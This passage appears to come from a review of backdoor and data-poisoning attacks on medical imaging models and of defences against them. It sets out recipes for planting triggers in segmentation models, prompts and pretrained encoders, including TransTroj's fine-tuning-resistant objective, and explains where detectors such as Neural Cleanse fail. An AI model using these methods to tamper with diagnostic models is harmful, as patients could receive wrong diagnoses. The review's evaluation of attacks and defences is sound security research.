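Segmentation software labels every pixel, for instance as tumour, kidney or background, which makes a backdoor harder to plant. In their kidney CT experiment, Feng and colleagues poisoned 30% of the data so that the model would mark tumour as healthy kidney. It did so for 71.4% of tumour pixels. The overlap between the predicted and true tumour (shared area divided by combined area) was 54.5% on clean scans, compared with 56.2% for an untampered model. The tampered model's overlap fell to 21.0% on scans containing the trigger.

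Part of that 71.4% is probably ordinary error. An older trigger that warps the image scored 21.7% on the same measure but lowered the tumour overlap by only about three points, which suggests the models mislabel perhaps a fifth of tumour pixels anyway. Even so, the fall from 54.5% to 21.0% is a real effect. A third experiment, on drawing boxes around artefacts in endoscopy images, mostly failed. With 20% of the data poisoned, the model misnamed 16.6% of the boxes.

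*StealthMark* measured how often simple triggers occur by accident in colonoscopy images, many of which contain black borders and lettering. When the trigger was a black edge, between 43% and 56% of clean images activated the backdoor, depending on the model. When it was a small coloured patch, about 15% of clean images did so on two of the models and almost none on the third, the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation model. Accidental activation mostly works against an attacker, because it damages ordinary performance and raises suspicion. But if nobody investigates, patients could get wrong results without anyone having inserted a trigger.

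*StealthMark* plants a backdoor for a benign reason, to let owners prove that someone copied their model. The trigger changes the probabilities behind the segmentation outline but not the outline itself, and a separate program detects the change. On SAM, detection usually exceeded 95%, with less than a one-point loss in segmentation quality. Further training on a quarter of the original colonoscopy data lowered detection from 98% to 72%. In another test, detection was still 51% when the hidden change was almost zero, so the measure's floor is probably near 50%, which makes the drop to 72% larger than it looks.

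Models that take instructions from the user seem to resist plain data poisoning. In *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) attacked SAM2, the video version of SAM, in which a user points at an object and the model follows it. Standard poisoning succeeded less than 5% of the time because the model kept attending to the object the user had picked. The researchers then used two stages of training. They first changed the image encoder so that any frame containing the trigger produced one chosen embedding, while clean frames kept their old ones. They then trained the part that draws outlines to return an empty outline for that embedding, whatever the user pointed at. With 5% of the data poisoned, one version reached a 95.3% success rate.

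These tests used everyday video, but developers have built medical models on SAM2, including MedSAM2 and BioSAM2. If the result holds for medical images, a dishonest data supplier would probably fail with standard triggers, and a dishonest training contractor would succeed. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) also inserted backdoors into SAM and other transformer models on non-medical images, by optimising the trigger as well as altering the labels. Defences lag behind these attacks, and most are adapted from methods for classifiers, according to *RePAIR* (2026).

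### A tampered prompt from a service provider

A dishonest service can return a backdoored prompt without changing the model's weights. Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues were the first to test this on medical models, in *BAPLe* (2024).

The attack uses the way image-text models classify. The model turns the image into an embedding, does the same for a short text about each class, and picks the class whose text is closest. The prompt's trained vectors, p, replace the usual opening words of that text, such as "a histopathology image of", and the class name follows. The attacker trains p together with a faint noise pattern δ:

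minimise over p and δ: Σ ℓ(f(x; p), y) over clean images + Σ ℓ(f((x + δ) ⊕ patch; p), t) over poisoned images

where no pixel of δ may exceed 8/255 of the brightness range.

The symbol ⊕ means stamping a small patch on the image, here 24 × 24 pixels in the bottom left corner, and t is the attacker's class. The weights are fixed, unlike in the basic backdoor recipe. Each training step adjusts the prompt, then adjusts the noise and trims it back to its limit. The noise moves triggered images towards the text for the attacker's class, and the prompt moves that text towards the images.

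On a set of colon tissue images, the attack succeeded 82.8% of the time with the patch alone, 93.7% with the noise alone and 99.9% with both. Success rose with the number of training images per class, from under 1% with two to 93.8% with twelve and 99.9% with 32. *BAPLe* gives the poisoned share as 5% but also as 8 images out of 288, which is 2.8%. The discrepancy hardly matters, since success was already 95.2% at 3%. Stronger noise or a larger patch would have been easier to notice and also lowered accuracy on clean images, which fell from about 91% to 70% with a 32 × 32 patch.

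Such a small dataset favours the prompt attack. When the attacker instead fine-tuned all of MedCLIP on the same small number of COVID X-rays, three older triggers reached only 57% to 58%. Hanif and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a large network memorises a small training set.

### Results on four medical models

*BAPLe++* repeats the attack and adds a test of copying and a repair method. It covers two X-ray models, MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP, and two tissue-slide models, PLIP and QuiltNet. The researchers tested each model on three of six public datasets, with 32 training images per class and a stated poisoning rate of 5%. They used each class in turn as the attacker's target and averaged the results. Their attack success rate properly excludes images that already belong to the target class.

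| Model | Dataset | Accuracy, clean prompt | Accuracy, tampered prompt | Attack success | Attack success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | COVID | 0.822 | 0.813 | 0.996 | 0.051 |
| MedCLIP | RSNA18 (pneumonia) | 0.603 | 0.610 | 0.995 | 0.334 |
| MedCLIP | MIMIC (chest X-rays) | 0.585 | 0.472 | 0.991 | 0.192 |
| BiomedCLIP | COVID | 0.843 | 0.841 | 1.000 | 0.544 |
| BiomedCLIP | RSNA18 | 0.582 | 0.636 | 0.999 | 0.308 |
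| BiomedCLIP | MIMIC | 0.351 | 0.368 | 0.996 | 0.425 |
| PLIP | Kather (colon tissue) | 0.908 | 0.878 | 0.982 | 0.212 |
| PLIP | PanNuke (cell nuclei) | 0.811 | 0.834 | 0.964 | 0.466 |
| PLIP | DigestPath (digestive tissue) | 0.920 | 0.902 | 0.968 | 0.369 |
| QuiltNet | Kather | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.955 | 0.666 |
| QuiltNet | PanNuke | 0.829 | 0.810 | 0.905 | 0.516 |
| QuiltNet | DigestPath | 0.906 | 0.903 | 0.820 | 0.664 |

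In eleven of the twelve rows, the tampered prompt was at most three points less accurate than the clean one. The exception is MedCLIP on MIMIC, where accuracy fell by 11 points. A hospital would probably notice that drop if it had its own clean prompt, but one that outsourced the training has no clean prompt to compare against. Small differences in the table mean little, because the clean figures come from the 2024 experiments and the tampered ones from new runs.

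In four of the six X-ray rows, even the untampered prompt was right only about 60% of the time or less. Nobody should use such a classifier on patients, so a backdoor in it is mainly a demonstration. The COVID and tissue results matter more because those models are accurate enough that someone might want to use them.

Some models are easier to attack than others. In prompt learning, the older method, which uses a fixed patch and no learned noise, already succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on BiomedCLIP, but only 28% to 51% of the time on MedCLIP.

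*BAPLe++* does not report attack success for the clean prompt, on the ground that it is undefined there. But one could measure it by adding the trigger to test images, giving them to a model with a clean prompt, and counting how many the model assigns to the attacker's class. This control matters because the attacker tuned the noise against the same frozen image encoder that everyone else uses, so the noise may partly work as an ordinary adversarial example, which fools the model whatever the prompt. If so, discarding the attacker's prompt would remove only part of the danger.

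### Copying the prompt to another model

People share prompts, so a tampered prompt may end up on a model it was not made for. *BAPLe++* tests this by moving the prompt and its noise to a second model without further training, then comparing the results with those of an attack made directly for that model.

Attack success fell by less than 10 points when backdoors made on MedCLIP were used on BiomedCLIP, but by much more in the other direction. BiomedCLIP's vulnerability to plain patches may explain some of this, since a model that responds to almost any trigger will also respond to one made on another model.

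When a prompt was copied between PLIP and QuiltNet, the attack's success depended more on the dataset than on the direction of copying. Copying worked worst on Kather and best on DigestPath, where the attack remained almost as effective as before. However, clean accuracy on DigestPath dropped substantially after copying. A user who tested the copied prompt on some ordinary slides would see that it performed badly and might discard it for that reason alone.

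### Repairing the prompt, or training a new one

The repair method in *BAPLe++*, DePLe, trains a fresh prompt on a small set of clean labelled images and pushes it away from the suspect one:

minimise over p: (classification error of p on clean images) − (average squared distance between the class texts under p and under the suspect prompt)

The idea is that the new prompt should avoid the region marked by the suspect prompt, where class texts align with triggered images. The model's weights don't change.

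The best result was MedCLIP on COVID, where attack success fell from 0.996 to 0.051. After repair, attack success averaged about 0.40 across all twelve rows and remained above 0.5 in four. Some of the remaining attack success is ordinary error, because a model that is right 37% of the time will often choose the attacker's class by mistake. Ordinary error can't explain QuiltNet on Kather, where the repaired model was 96% accurate on clean images but still gave the attacker's answer on 67% of triggered ones. There the noise seems to affect the encoder even without the original prompt, which the missing control would have tested.

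DePLe usually beat simple image treatments such as blurring, but heavy JPEG compression did better against the attack on two of the three QuiltNet datasets. Compression also raised clean accuracy slightly on one of those two datasets, but lowered it by 12 points on the other.

Anyone who can run DePLe has clean labelled images and access to the model, so they could instead ignore the suspect prompt and train a new one. *BAPLe++* compares the two approaches only on clean accuracy, where DePLe's gains disappear without the push away from the suspect prompt. It reports no attack success rate for a prompt trained on clean images alone, so the evidence doesn't show that keeping the suspect prompt as a reference makes a model safer. Until someone runs that comparison, training a new prompt in-house seems more sensible because it is simpler and doesn't depend on anything the attacker made.

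The tests also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the repair. An attacker who knew about it could train the noise against many prompts at once, so that it would still work after the hospital switched to a new prompt. *BAPLe++* leaves such attacks to future work.

### How close the tests come to a hospital

Researchers added nearly all these triggers by computer to image files they already had. The exception is the pen marks, which dermatologists had drawn for their own reasons, and nobody tried marking a new patient to fool a model. These experiments don't show whether an attacker could get a trigger into a hospital's images.

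The medical datasets are nearly all public collections, and the training and test images generally come from the same one. A product would also receive images from other scanners, prepared with other software. These differences could weaken a trigger, as brightness rescaling does to the MRI background trigger, or set it off by accident, as black borders do in colonoscopy images.

No study had a radiologist read scans with the tampered model's help. *StealthMark* came closest, showing five senior clinicians a mix of original and triggered images without telling them which was which. They could not pick out the black edges or the noise. They noticed the patches and lettering but said these would not affect a diagnosis. The clinicians judged only the images and never saw a wrong answer from the model. A radiologist might well overrule software that misses a large pneumothorax, but a small one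 that is easy to overlook would be a harder test.

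## Experiments with tampered pretrained models

In the attacks on medical images described so far, the attacker supplied the training data or ran the training. An attacker who posts a tampered encoder on a model hub has less control, because the company that downloads it will train it further on its own clean X-rays. Whether the backdoor survives depends mostly on how much of the encoder the company retrains and whether the attacker prepared for that retraining.

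### BadNets and the Swedish traffic signs

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started this line of research with *BadNets*. They trained a network to recognise American traffic signs and planted a backdoor triggered by a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. When the square was present, the network was right only 1.3% of the time. They then simulated an unsuspecting user who downloads this network to recognise Swedish signs. The user keeps the convolutional layers, which detect edges and shapes, and retrains the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish images.

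The resulting network was 74.9% accurate on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the square. For a Swedish network built from an untampered American one, accuracy was 72.7% on ordinary signs and 70.2% on signs with the square, so the square alone explains only a small part of the drop.

The paper's better-known figure, a 25% drop, comes from a strengthened attack. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present, and multiplied their input weights by 20 before release. Accuracy on signs with the trigger then fell to 45.1%, 25 points below that of an untampered network on the same signs. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%, but a user with no untampered network for comparison might not notice.

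The backdoor therefore survived retraining, but in a much weaker form. The attack aimed only to cause errors, so it doesn't show that an attacker could still choose the model's answer after retraining, as someone would need to do to make a scanner report "no pneumothorax".

The same paper examined how developers obtained pretrained models in 2017. The most popular source, the Caffe Model Zoo, listed 39 models on a wiki page that an attacker could edit, and the weights were usually stored on outside servers. Many entries gave a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, which the official download script checked. But 22 entries had no hash, and the hash for a model called Network in Network didn't match its file. That entry had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspect that the model's author updated the weights and forgot to update the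 hash. That is probably right, but a malicious swap would have produced the same mismatch. Developers also converted the zoo's models for TensorFlow, Keras and other toolkits, so an altered file could have reached users of those toolkits too.

### Why a new classifier inherits the problem

An encoder E turns an image x into an embedding E(x), and the developer's new classifier g turns that embedding into a diagnosis. The classifier never receives the image itself. Suppose an attacker has altered the encoder so that an X-ray with the trigger Δ gets the same embedding as an X-ray of a healthy patient:

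E(x + Δ) = E(x_healthy), and therefore g(E(x + Δ)) = g(E(x_healthy)) for any g

If a tampered encoder gives a sick patient's X-ray carrying the trigger the same embedding as a healthy patient's X-ray, a classifier g that sees only the embeddings must give both the same label. If g is right about the healthy patient, it is therefore wrong about the sick one. Better labels or longer training of g won't fix this, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about g. Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, make this argument for networks whose first layers stay frozen. In practice the two embeddings only roughly match, so a classifier could sometimes still separate them.

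Full fine-tuning changes E too, so the match can break. Networks tend to lose behavior that further training doesn't reinforce, and clean X-rays don't contain the trigger. But training adjusts a neuron's weights only if some training image activates it, so a neuron that no clean image activates stays as the attacker left it. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

### Frozen encoders

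Shen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, tested encoders that learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, a method medical foundation models also use. They froze each encoder and trained a new classification layer on small everyday pictures.

In the release-stage attack, the attacker downloads a public encoder, alters it so that triggered images get nearly the same embedding as a reference image from a target class, and reposts it. Unlike in BadNets, the attacker chooses the class to which triggered images are assigned. The attacker doesn't know the later developer's dataset or training schedule, but must guess a class that the developer will use. After the new layer was trained, the attack succeeded 90% to 99% of the time on two datasets with ten classes, and 66% to 68% on one with 100 classes. Untampered models assigned the same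 images to the attacker's class about 10% of the time on the ten-class datasets and 1% on the 100-class dataset.

Poisoning the pretraining data worked much less reliably. These images have no labels, so the attacker can only add a trigger to pictures of the target class and hope that the encoder links the trigger to that class. One trigger per image barely raised success (53.0%, against 50.2% for an untampered model), apparently because the training method hides 75% of each image and usually hides the trigger as well. Nine copies of the trigger raised success to 98.9%, but an untampered model already gave the attacker's answer on 57.0% of those images. The difference was larger on a second dataset, at 97.7% against 17.5% for an untampered model. A different type of encoder reached only 15.7% there, against 12.5%, and a plain white square didn't work at all as a trigger.

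The poisoned images made up 4.5% of a pretraining set with 20 classes. If the classes were about equal in size, the attacker altered about 90% of the images in the target class. Few people could do that to a large collection gathered from many hospitals. This supports Jin and colleagues' view that models are more vulnerable to tampering at release than during pretraining.

### Brain scans, heart traces and MedCLIP

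Wang, Nepal and colleagues attacked networks that classify brain MRI scans and electrocardiograms (ECGs). They assumed an attacker who has the pretrained network's weights and knows which layers a later developer will freeze, but has none of the original training data.

The attacker first picks neurons that respond weakly to clean inputs, but not so weakly that an engineer would prune them. The attacker then computes a small trigger that makes them fire strongly, and finally retrains only the connections between those neurons and the output.

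On MRI scans, the attack succeeded 93.2% of the time on one set of images and 99.2% on another, typically by getting the classifier to label a tumour as normal. On two ECG networks, it succeeded 91.3% to 99.8% of the time. The MRI figures may be unreliable because copies of the same scan could be in both the training and test sets. The researchers expanded the dataset from 253 scans to 2,065 with altered copies, apparently before they set aside a fifth for testing. The tampered MRI classifier was also only 76.1% accurate on clean scans.

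A bigger problem is that the researchers measured these rates without any defence, and the paper treats fine-tuning as a defence, so the MRI result doesn't show that the backdoor survives clean training. The ECG result comes closer to showing this. After pruning and fine-tuning, the attack's success rate against one ECG network was 93.3%, down from 94.7%. When the attacker skipped the step designed to withstand those defences, it was 38.2%. For a face-recognition network, the rates were 95.4% with that step and 31.5% without it.

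Wang, Nepal and colleagues also compared partial with full tuning. At one setting, the attack fooled the network on more than 80% of triggered inputs with partial tuning and more than 40% with full tuning. It is plausible that full tuning weakens the attack, but the paper describes the two conditions inconsistently, so the percentages aren't very informative.

Jin and colleagues tampered with MedCLIP, a medical foundation model, at the release stage. They first pushed the embeddings of triggered X-rays away from their original positions while keeping clean ones in place, then trained the model on a few triggered X-rays with false labels. Because MedCLIP matches images and texts by label, one false label spreads across a training batch. The attack was much weaker with one image per batch, but already close to full strength with four.

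On COVID X-rays, a white square of 32 × 32 pixels produced the attacker's chosen diagnosis more than 99% of the time, while accuracy on clean images was about 79% to 80%. A blended-frequency trigger, the kind Feng and colleagues used, also exceeded 99% on both COVID and pneumonia X-rays. A black square on the pneumonia X-rays succeeded only 63% of the time with one version of the encoder and 47% with the other. Half of those test images showed pneumonia. If the researchers counted images already in the target class, a model unaffected by the square would score about 50%, so this trigger may have had no effect.

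The paper gives the poisoned share as 0.05%, 0.5% and 5% in different places. This hundredfold difference matters for judging how much mislabelling MedCLIP can tolerate.

These tests used the tampered MedCLIP to classify X-rays directly, without fine-tuning it on clean data or adding a new classifier, so the results apply to a hospital that uses the file as supplied. Another test by Jin and colleagues is more relevant to a company that adds its own classifier. It used only the first step of the attack, which scrambles embeddings without favouring any diagnosis. Accuracy on a ten-class task was about 54% on clean X-rays, 21% with a patch and 13% with blended frequencies. A new classifier on the frozen encoder would probably make many similar errors, though the attacker wouldn't control which diagnosis it gave.

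### When the developer retrains every weight

Backdoors are harder to preserve when the whole model is fine-tuned. In *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned full models for 20 passes on six sets of everyday images, from traffic signs to pets. Most older backdoors did badly. BadEncoder, which ties the trigger to the embedding of a target image, succeeded less than 10% of the time in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and dataset.

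Shen and colleagues had used BadEncoder's method for their release-stage attack. With a frozen transformer encoder, it succeeded 96.5% of the time on the CIFAR-10 dataset. When Wang, Liu and colleagues fully fine-tuned a transformer of the same size on the same dataset, the attack succeeded 0.09% of the time. The encoders had learned in different ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the gap is large. More fine-tuning also weakened NeuBA, another older attack, whose success rate on one dataset fell from 97.3% after the second pass to 46.3% after the twelfth.

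The researchers designed their own attack, TransTroj, to survive later training. Its trigger is faint noise that the original encoder already represents as similar to the target class, so training on clean images of that class can help preserve the link between the noise and the class. A patch in the corner never appears in the later developer's images, so the new training does nothing to maintain its effect.

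The attacker downloads ten pictures of the target class and averages their embeddings to get a reference r. The rest takes two steps, where F is the clean encoder, F̃ the tampered one, and s measures how similar two embeddings are:

Step 1, choose the noise δ: maximise the mean of s(F(x + δ), r), changing no pixel by more than 10 of 255 grey levels

Step 2, choose F̃: maximise the mean of s(F̃(x + δ), r) + λ × the mean of s(F̃(x), F(x))

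The first term in step 2 moves triggered images to the reference. The second term keeps clean images where they were, so the encoder remains useful. The attacker needs about 10,000 unlabelled images for x and does not need access to the later dataset, but the target class must appear in the later task.

TransTroj succeeded 91% to 100% of the time after full fine-tuning. In the least stable case with one encoder, success fell from 99.7% after the first pass to 98.7% after the last. Clean accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points and usually by less than one. One tampered encoder could also carry five triggers, each for a different class. Fainter noise was considerably less effective.

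Resetting the encoder's last layers before fine-tuning had little effect on the attack until the researchers reset four of them. The attack's success rate then dropped from 99.7% to 32.9%, but accuracy also fell from 88.3% to 79.5%, a large loss for a company that downloaded the encoder for its accuracy.

| Study | Stage attacked | What the attacker knew of the later task | Later training on clean data | Attack success, before → after |
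|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Release | Nothing specific, but the tasks were similar | Last three layers | 98.7% → 38.4% of triggered signs misread (29.8% with an honest network) |
| Shen and colleagues | Pretraining | Target class | New layer on a frozen encoder | Not given → 14–99% (2–57% if untampered) |
| Shen and colleagues | Release | Target class | New layer on a frozen encoder | Not given → 66–99% |
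| Wang, Nepal and colleagues, MRI | Release | Which layers stay frozen | Not tested separately | 93.2% → not given |
| Wang, Nepal and colleagues, ECG | Release | Which layers stay frozen | Fine-tuning, with pruning | 94.7% → 93.3% |
| Jin and colleagues | Release | Target diagnosis | None | 47–100% → not tested |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, BadEncoder | Release | Target class | Every weight | Not given → 0.1–81% |
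| Wang, Liu and colleagues, TransTroj | Release | Target class | Every weight | 99.7% → 98.7% in one case; 91–100% overall |

A company is therefore most exposed when it freezes a downloaded encoder, which is also the approach that requires the least compute. Full fine-tuning removes many older backdoors, but a developer can't count on it if the attacker planned for fine-tuning.

TransTroj's results may not hold for X-rays. Images of a sunflower and a dog have very different embeddings, but a chest X-ray with a small pneumothorax probably has an embedding close to that of one without. Ten normal X-rays might then give the attacker a poor target, especially once fine-tuning has separated the two groups. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that closely spaced classes explain their weakest result. The fine-tuning also used small learning rates, so each step changed the weights only slightly. A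 company with a large dataset and more aggressive training might weaken the backdoor more.

These experiments altered the encoder of only one medical foundation model, MedCLIP. The attacks on BiomedCLIP, PLIP and QuiltNet changed the prompt, not the encoder. None of the experiments described here included UNI, CONCHv1.5, Virchow2, Hibou or MedGemma. BiomedCLIP's image encoder has the same basic design and size as the transformers that Shen, Wang and their colleagues attacked, so its architecture is unlikely to protect it. It remains uncertain how well a backdoor in such a model would survive a hospital's own fine-tuning.

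### Misleading images without any tampering

TransTroj's first step uses only the clean encoder, and the noise it produces may already fool some models built from that encoder. The main results don't include a test of the same noise on an untampered model, so they don't show how much of the attack's success comes from the altered weights. This suggests that public weights pose a second risk by helping outsiders craft misleading images even when nobody has tampered with the model.

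Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021) measured this risk in *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*. In their experiments, an attacker who can't see or query the hospital's model trains a substitute, computes noise that fools it, and adds that noise to images meant for the hospital's model. The noise changes each pixel by at most 1% of the brightness range. Both models were trained from either ImageNet weights or random ones. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0 means that the model ranks every diseased image below every healthy one.

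| Images | Starting weights of both models | No attack | Substitute with same architecture | Substitute with different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Retinal photographs | Random | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Chest X-rays | ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Chest X-rays | Random | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Lymph node tissue | ImageNet | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
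| Lymph node tissue | Random | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.71 |

Shared ImageNet weights made the attack much more effective in ophthalmology and radiology, even across architectures, but less effective in pathology. Bortsova and colleagues note that pretraining improved performance on clean images most for retinal photographs, less for X-rays and not at all for tissue. They suggest that models which benefit more from pretraining also retain more of what they learned from it, and so make more similar mistakes. Three datasets are weak evidence for a general rule, but if it holds, a medical encoder that improves performance more than ImageNet pretraining does could also make the products built on it more alike in their mistakes.

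The noise itself wasn't the cause. When the researchers shuffled its pixels at random, performance hardly changed.

In these tests, the attacker had the same training data as the hospital. Another experiment is closer to the situation of a small company, which usually has private data. The hospital's model was trained on a tenth as many images, and the attacker's substitute on a separate set. With ImageNet weights and the same architecture, the retinal model still fell from 0.88 to 0.13. The X-ray model fell only from 0.69 to 0.58 and the tissue model from 0.79 to 0.73.

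The attack barely affected models trained from random weights on the small datasets. But the retinal model scored only 0.61 even before the attack, which is little better than guessing and too low for a marketable product. Giving up pretraining is a poor defence when the product needs pretraining to work. Bortsova and colleagues recommend random weights only where performance doesn't suffer much.

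They also advise companies not to publish a product's architecture, starting weights or training data, while keeping the evaluation methods public. Secrecy would help somewhat. When the attacker wrongly assumed random starting weights, the score of the pretrained retinal model with the same architecture fell to 0.80 instead of 0.00. But ImageNet is such a common starting point that an attacker could guess it. And if a company also hides its starting weights from its customers, they can't check whether the product was built from a tampered file.

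## Experiments on detecting and removing backdoors

A buyer's chance of finding a backdoor depends on what the buyer can access. A company that assembled its own training set can examine the images. A company that downloaded a checkpoint has the weights and perhaps some clean scans of its own. A hospital that bought a finished product can usually only submit scans and see the outputs. Researchers have built defences for all three situations, mostly using street signs and everyday photographs. Gao and colleagues concluded in 2020 that no single defence stops every kind of backdoor, and later experiments have not overturned that conclusion.

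### Searching the training data

Suppose someone stamps a white square on a pneumonia X-ray and relabels it "normal". The trained network will call that image normal because of the square, but it calls other images normal because the lungs look healthy. The stamped image's embedding therefore often differs from those of the other normal images, and two methods from 2018 look for that difference. Both need the whole training set and a network trained on it.

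Activation clustering, which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, introduced, takes all the images with the same label and sorts their embeddings into two groups. A small, separate group is suspicious. Spectral signatures, a method by Tran, Li and Madry, gives each image a score instead:

score = ⟨a − ā, v⟩²

Here a is the image's embedding, ā is the average embedding for its class, and v is the direction in which the class's embeddings vary most. Poisoned images tend to lie far from the average along v, so they get high scores.

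Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, tested both methods on 4,708 small chest X-rays and on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 everyday pictures in ten classes. The trigger was a white 3 × 3 pixel square. In the X-ray test, the attacker wanted the model to label pneumonia as normal. The table gives averages over five runs. Its third column follows from the class sizes. If a class makes up a share q of the data and the attacker moves a further share p of the data into it, then p/(q + p) of the class is poisoned.

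| Images | Share of dataset poisoned | Share of target class poisoned | Poisoned images that clustering found | Area under the curve, spectral score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 4% | 99.6% | 0.986 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16% | 99.8% | 0.940 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 99.5% | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.545 |

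Clustering raised no false alarms on unpoisoned X-rays in any of the five runs. It wrongly flagged 3.5% of unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images in one run, 3.0% in another and none in the other three. Tamang has no explanation for the difference.

The spectral method's result on X-rays, 0.894, is close to the maximum possible under Tamang's scoring. Tamang converts each image's score to a rank within its class, so the top tenth of every class looks equally suspicious, even in a class with no poisoned images. With 10% of the X-rays poisoned, a method that ranked every poisoned image at the top of its class would therefore reach only about 0.90.

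Both methods failed in the last row, although the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. Clustering always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so the software ignores the smaller group if it holds more than 35% of the class. When half the class is poisoned, this rule probably causes the software to miss the attack. Tamang does not explain why the spectral method failed, but the formula suggests a reason. If half the class is poisoned, the class average lies midway between the clean and poisoned images. Both are then equally far from the average, and squaring removes the difference in direction.

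The danger depends on which diagnosis the attacker wants. In a dataset where 90% of scans are normal, relabelling every diseased scan as normal would make the "normal" class only 10% poisoned, well below the 35% limit. An attacker who wants false positives for a disease found in 5% of scans would exceed the limit by poisoning about 2.7% of the dataset. Clustering therefore looks better suited to catching hidden false negatives, which are arguably the more dangerous error.

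The X-rays measured only 28 × 28 pixels, so the square covered more than 1% of each image. A trigger with the same pixel dimensions would be tiny on a full-size X-ray. Tamang tested neither faint triggers, such as Feng and colleagues' blended frequencies, nor poison designed to avoid detection.

A customer that commissions training can search its own copy of the data for poisoned images, but it would find nothing if a dishonest contractor had added them after receiving the data. These methods suit a company that trains its own model on images or labels from elsewhere.

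### Reconstructing the trigger from the weights

A buyer who has the model's weights can search for the trigger itself. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the approach on which many later detectors build. It works because a backdoor reduces how much of an image must change to produce a chosen label. Making an untampered network call every face Bill Gates requires altering a large part of each photograph, but a small symbol is enough if the network has a backdoor for that name.

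The tester picks a class t and takes some clean images. For each pixel, a mask m between 0 and 1 sets how much of the original to replace, and a pattern p gives the replacement. The tester then searches for the mask and pattern that make this total as small as possible:

mean of ℓ(f((1 − m) × x + m × p), t) + λ × (sum of all values in m)

The first term pushes every image x towards class t. The second keeps the mask small, and λ balances the two. The tester repeats the search for every class and records the size of each final mask. A class with an abnormally small mask is probably the attacker's target.

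"Abnormally small" needs a definition. Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median:

index = |mask size − median| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. The method flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

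Say a network has five classes, with masks of 95, 102, 98, 100 and 21 pixels. The median is 98. The distances from it are 3, 4, 0, 2 and 77, and their median is 3. For the last class,

index = 77 ÷ (1.4826 × 3) ≈ 17

which is far above 2. None of the other four classes has an index above 0.9. The median and the MAD work well here because one extreme mask barely moves either of them, whereas it would drag down an ordinary average and inflate the standard deviation.

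### Why the rule fails for a yes-or-no diagnosis

Many medical classifiers have only two classes, such as pneumothorax and no pneumothorax. Call the mask sizes a and b, with a smaller than b. The median is (a + b)/2, and both masks lie exactly (b − a)/2 from it, so the MAD is also (b − a)/2. For both classes,

index = [(b − a)/2] ÷ [1.4826 × (b − a)/2] = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67

The mask sizes cancel out of the formula, so a network with masks of 100 and 2 pixels gets the same index as one with masks of 100 and 99 pixels, and that index is always below 2. If the two masks are the same size, the formula divides zero by zero.

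A third class helps only if the masks for the two untargeted classes are similar in size. With mask sizes of 100, 98 and 21, the smallest has an anomaly index of 26. If the 100 were 130, the index would fall to 1.6 and the backdoor would go undetected.

The reconstruction may still have worked in these cases. A two-pixel mask that makes every sick patient's X-ray register as normal should alarm anyone who sees it, but the tester has nothing to compare it with. The company could train several clean networks for the same task and measure their masks, but a company able to do that has less reason to use the suspect network. It could also set a fixed limit on mask size, though nobody has shown what limit would suit chest X-rays, where real signs of disease can also be small.

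The search also assumes a small trigger. A faint change to the whole image, like the blended frequencies, needs a mask that covers every pixel, so the mask's size does not reveal the backdoor.

### The TrojAI programme

The largest set of tests comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began in 2020. Research teams wrote detectors, and the US standards institute NIST ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The tests covered pictures, text, game-playing agents and malware detection, but not medical images.

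The teams settled on two main approaches, weight analysis and trigger reconstruction. In weight analysis, the tester checks a model's weights for statistical oddities without running any images through it. This is quick and works best on small models when the tester has other models for comparison, but becomes much less reliable on large ones. Trigger reconstruction takes more computing and was arguably more successful.

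Across five rounds of image classification, the best reconstruction detector had an area under the curve between 0.86 and 0.93. This is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Results varied widely between teams. In the February 2021 round, one team scored 0.93 and another 0.61.

Reese and colleagues call false alarms a persistent challenge, but their results table doesn't give false alarm rates. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an area under the ROC curve of 0.93 would catch roughly 67% of backdoored models when the tester accepts false alarms on 5% of clean ones. But backdoored models may be rare. If 1 in 1,000 models on a hub had a backdoor, a company that scanned all 1,000 would get about 50 false alarms and have a two-in-three chance of catching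 the backdoored one. Half the models in the training collection for one TrojAI image round were backdoored, which is a much easier setting for a detector.

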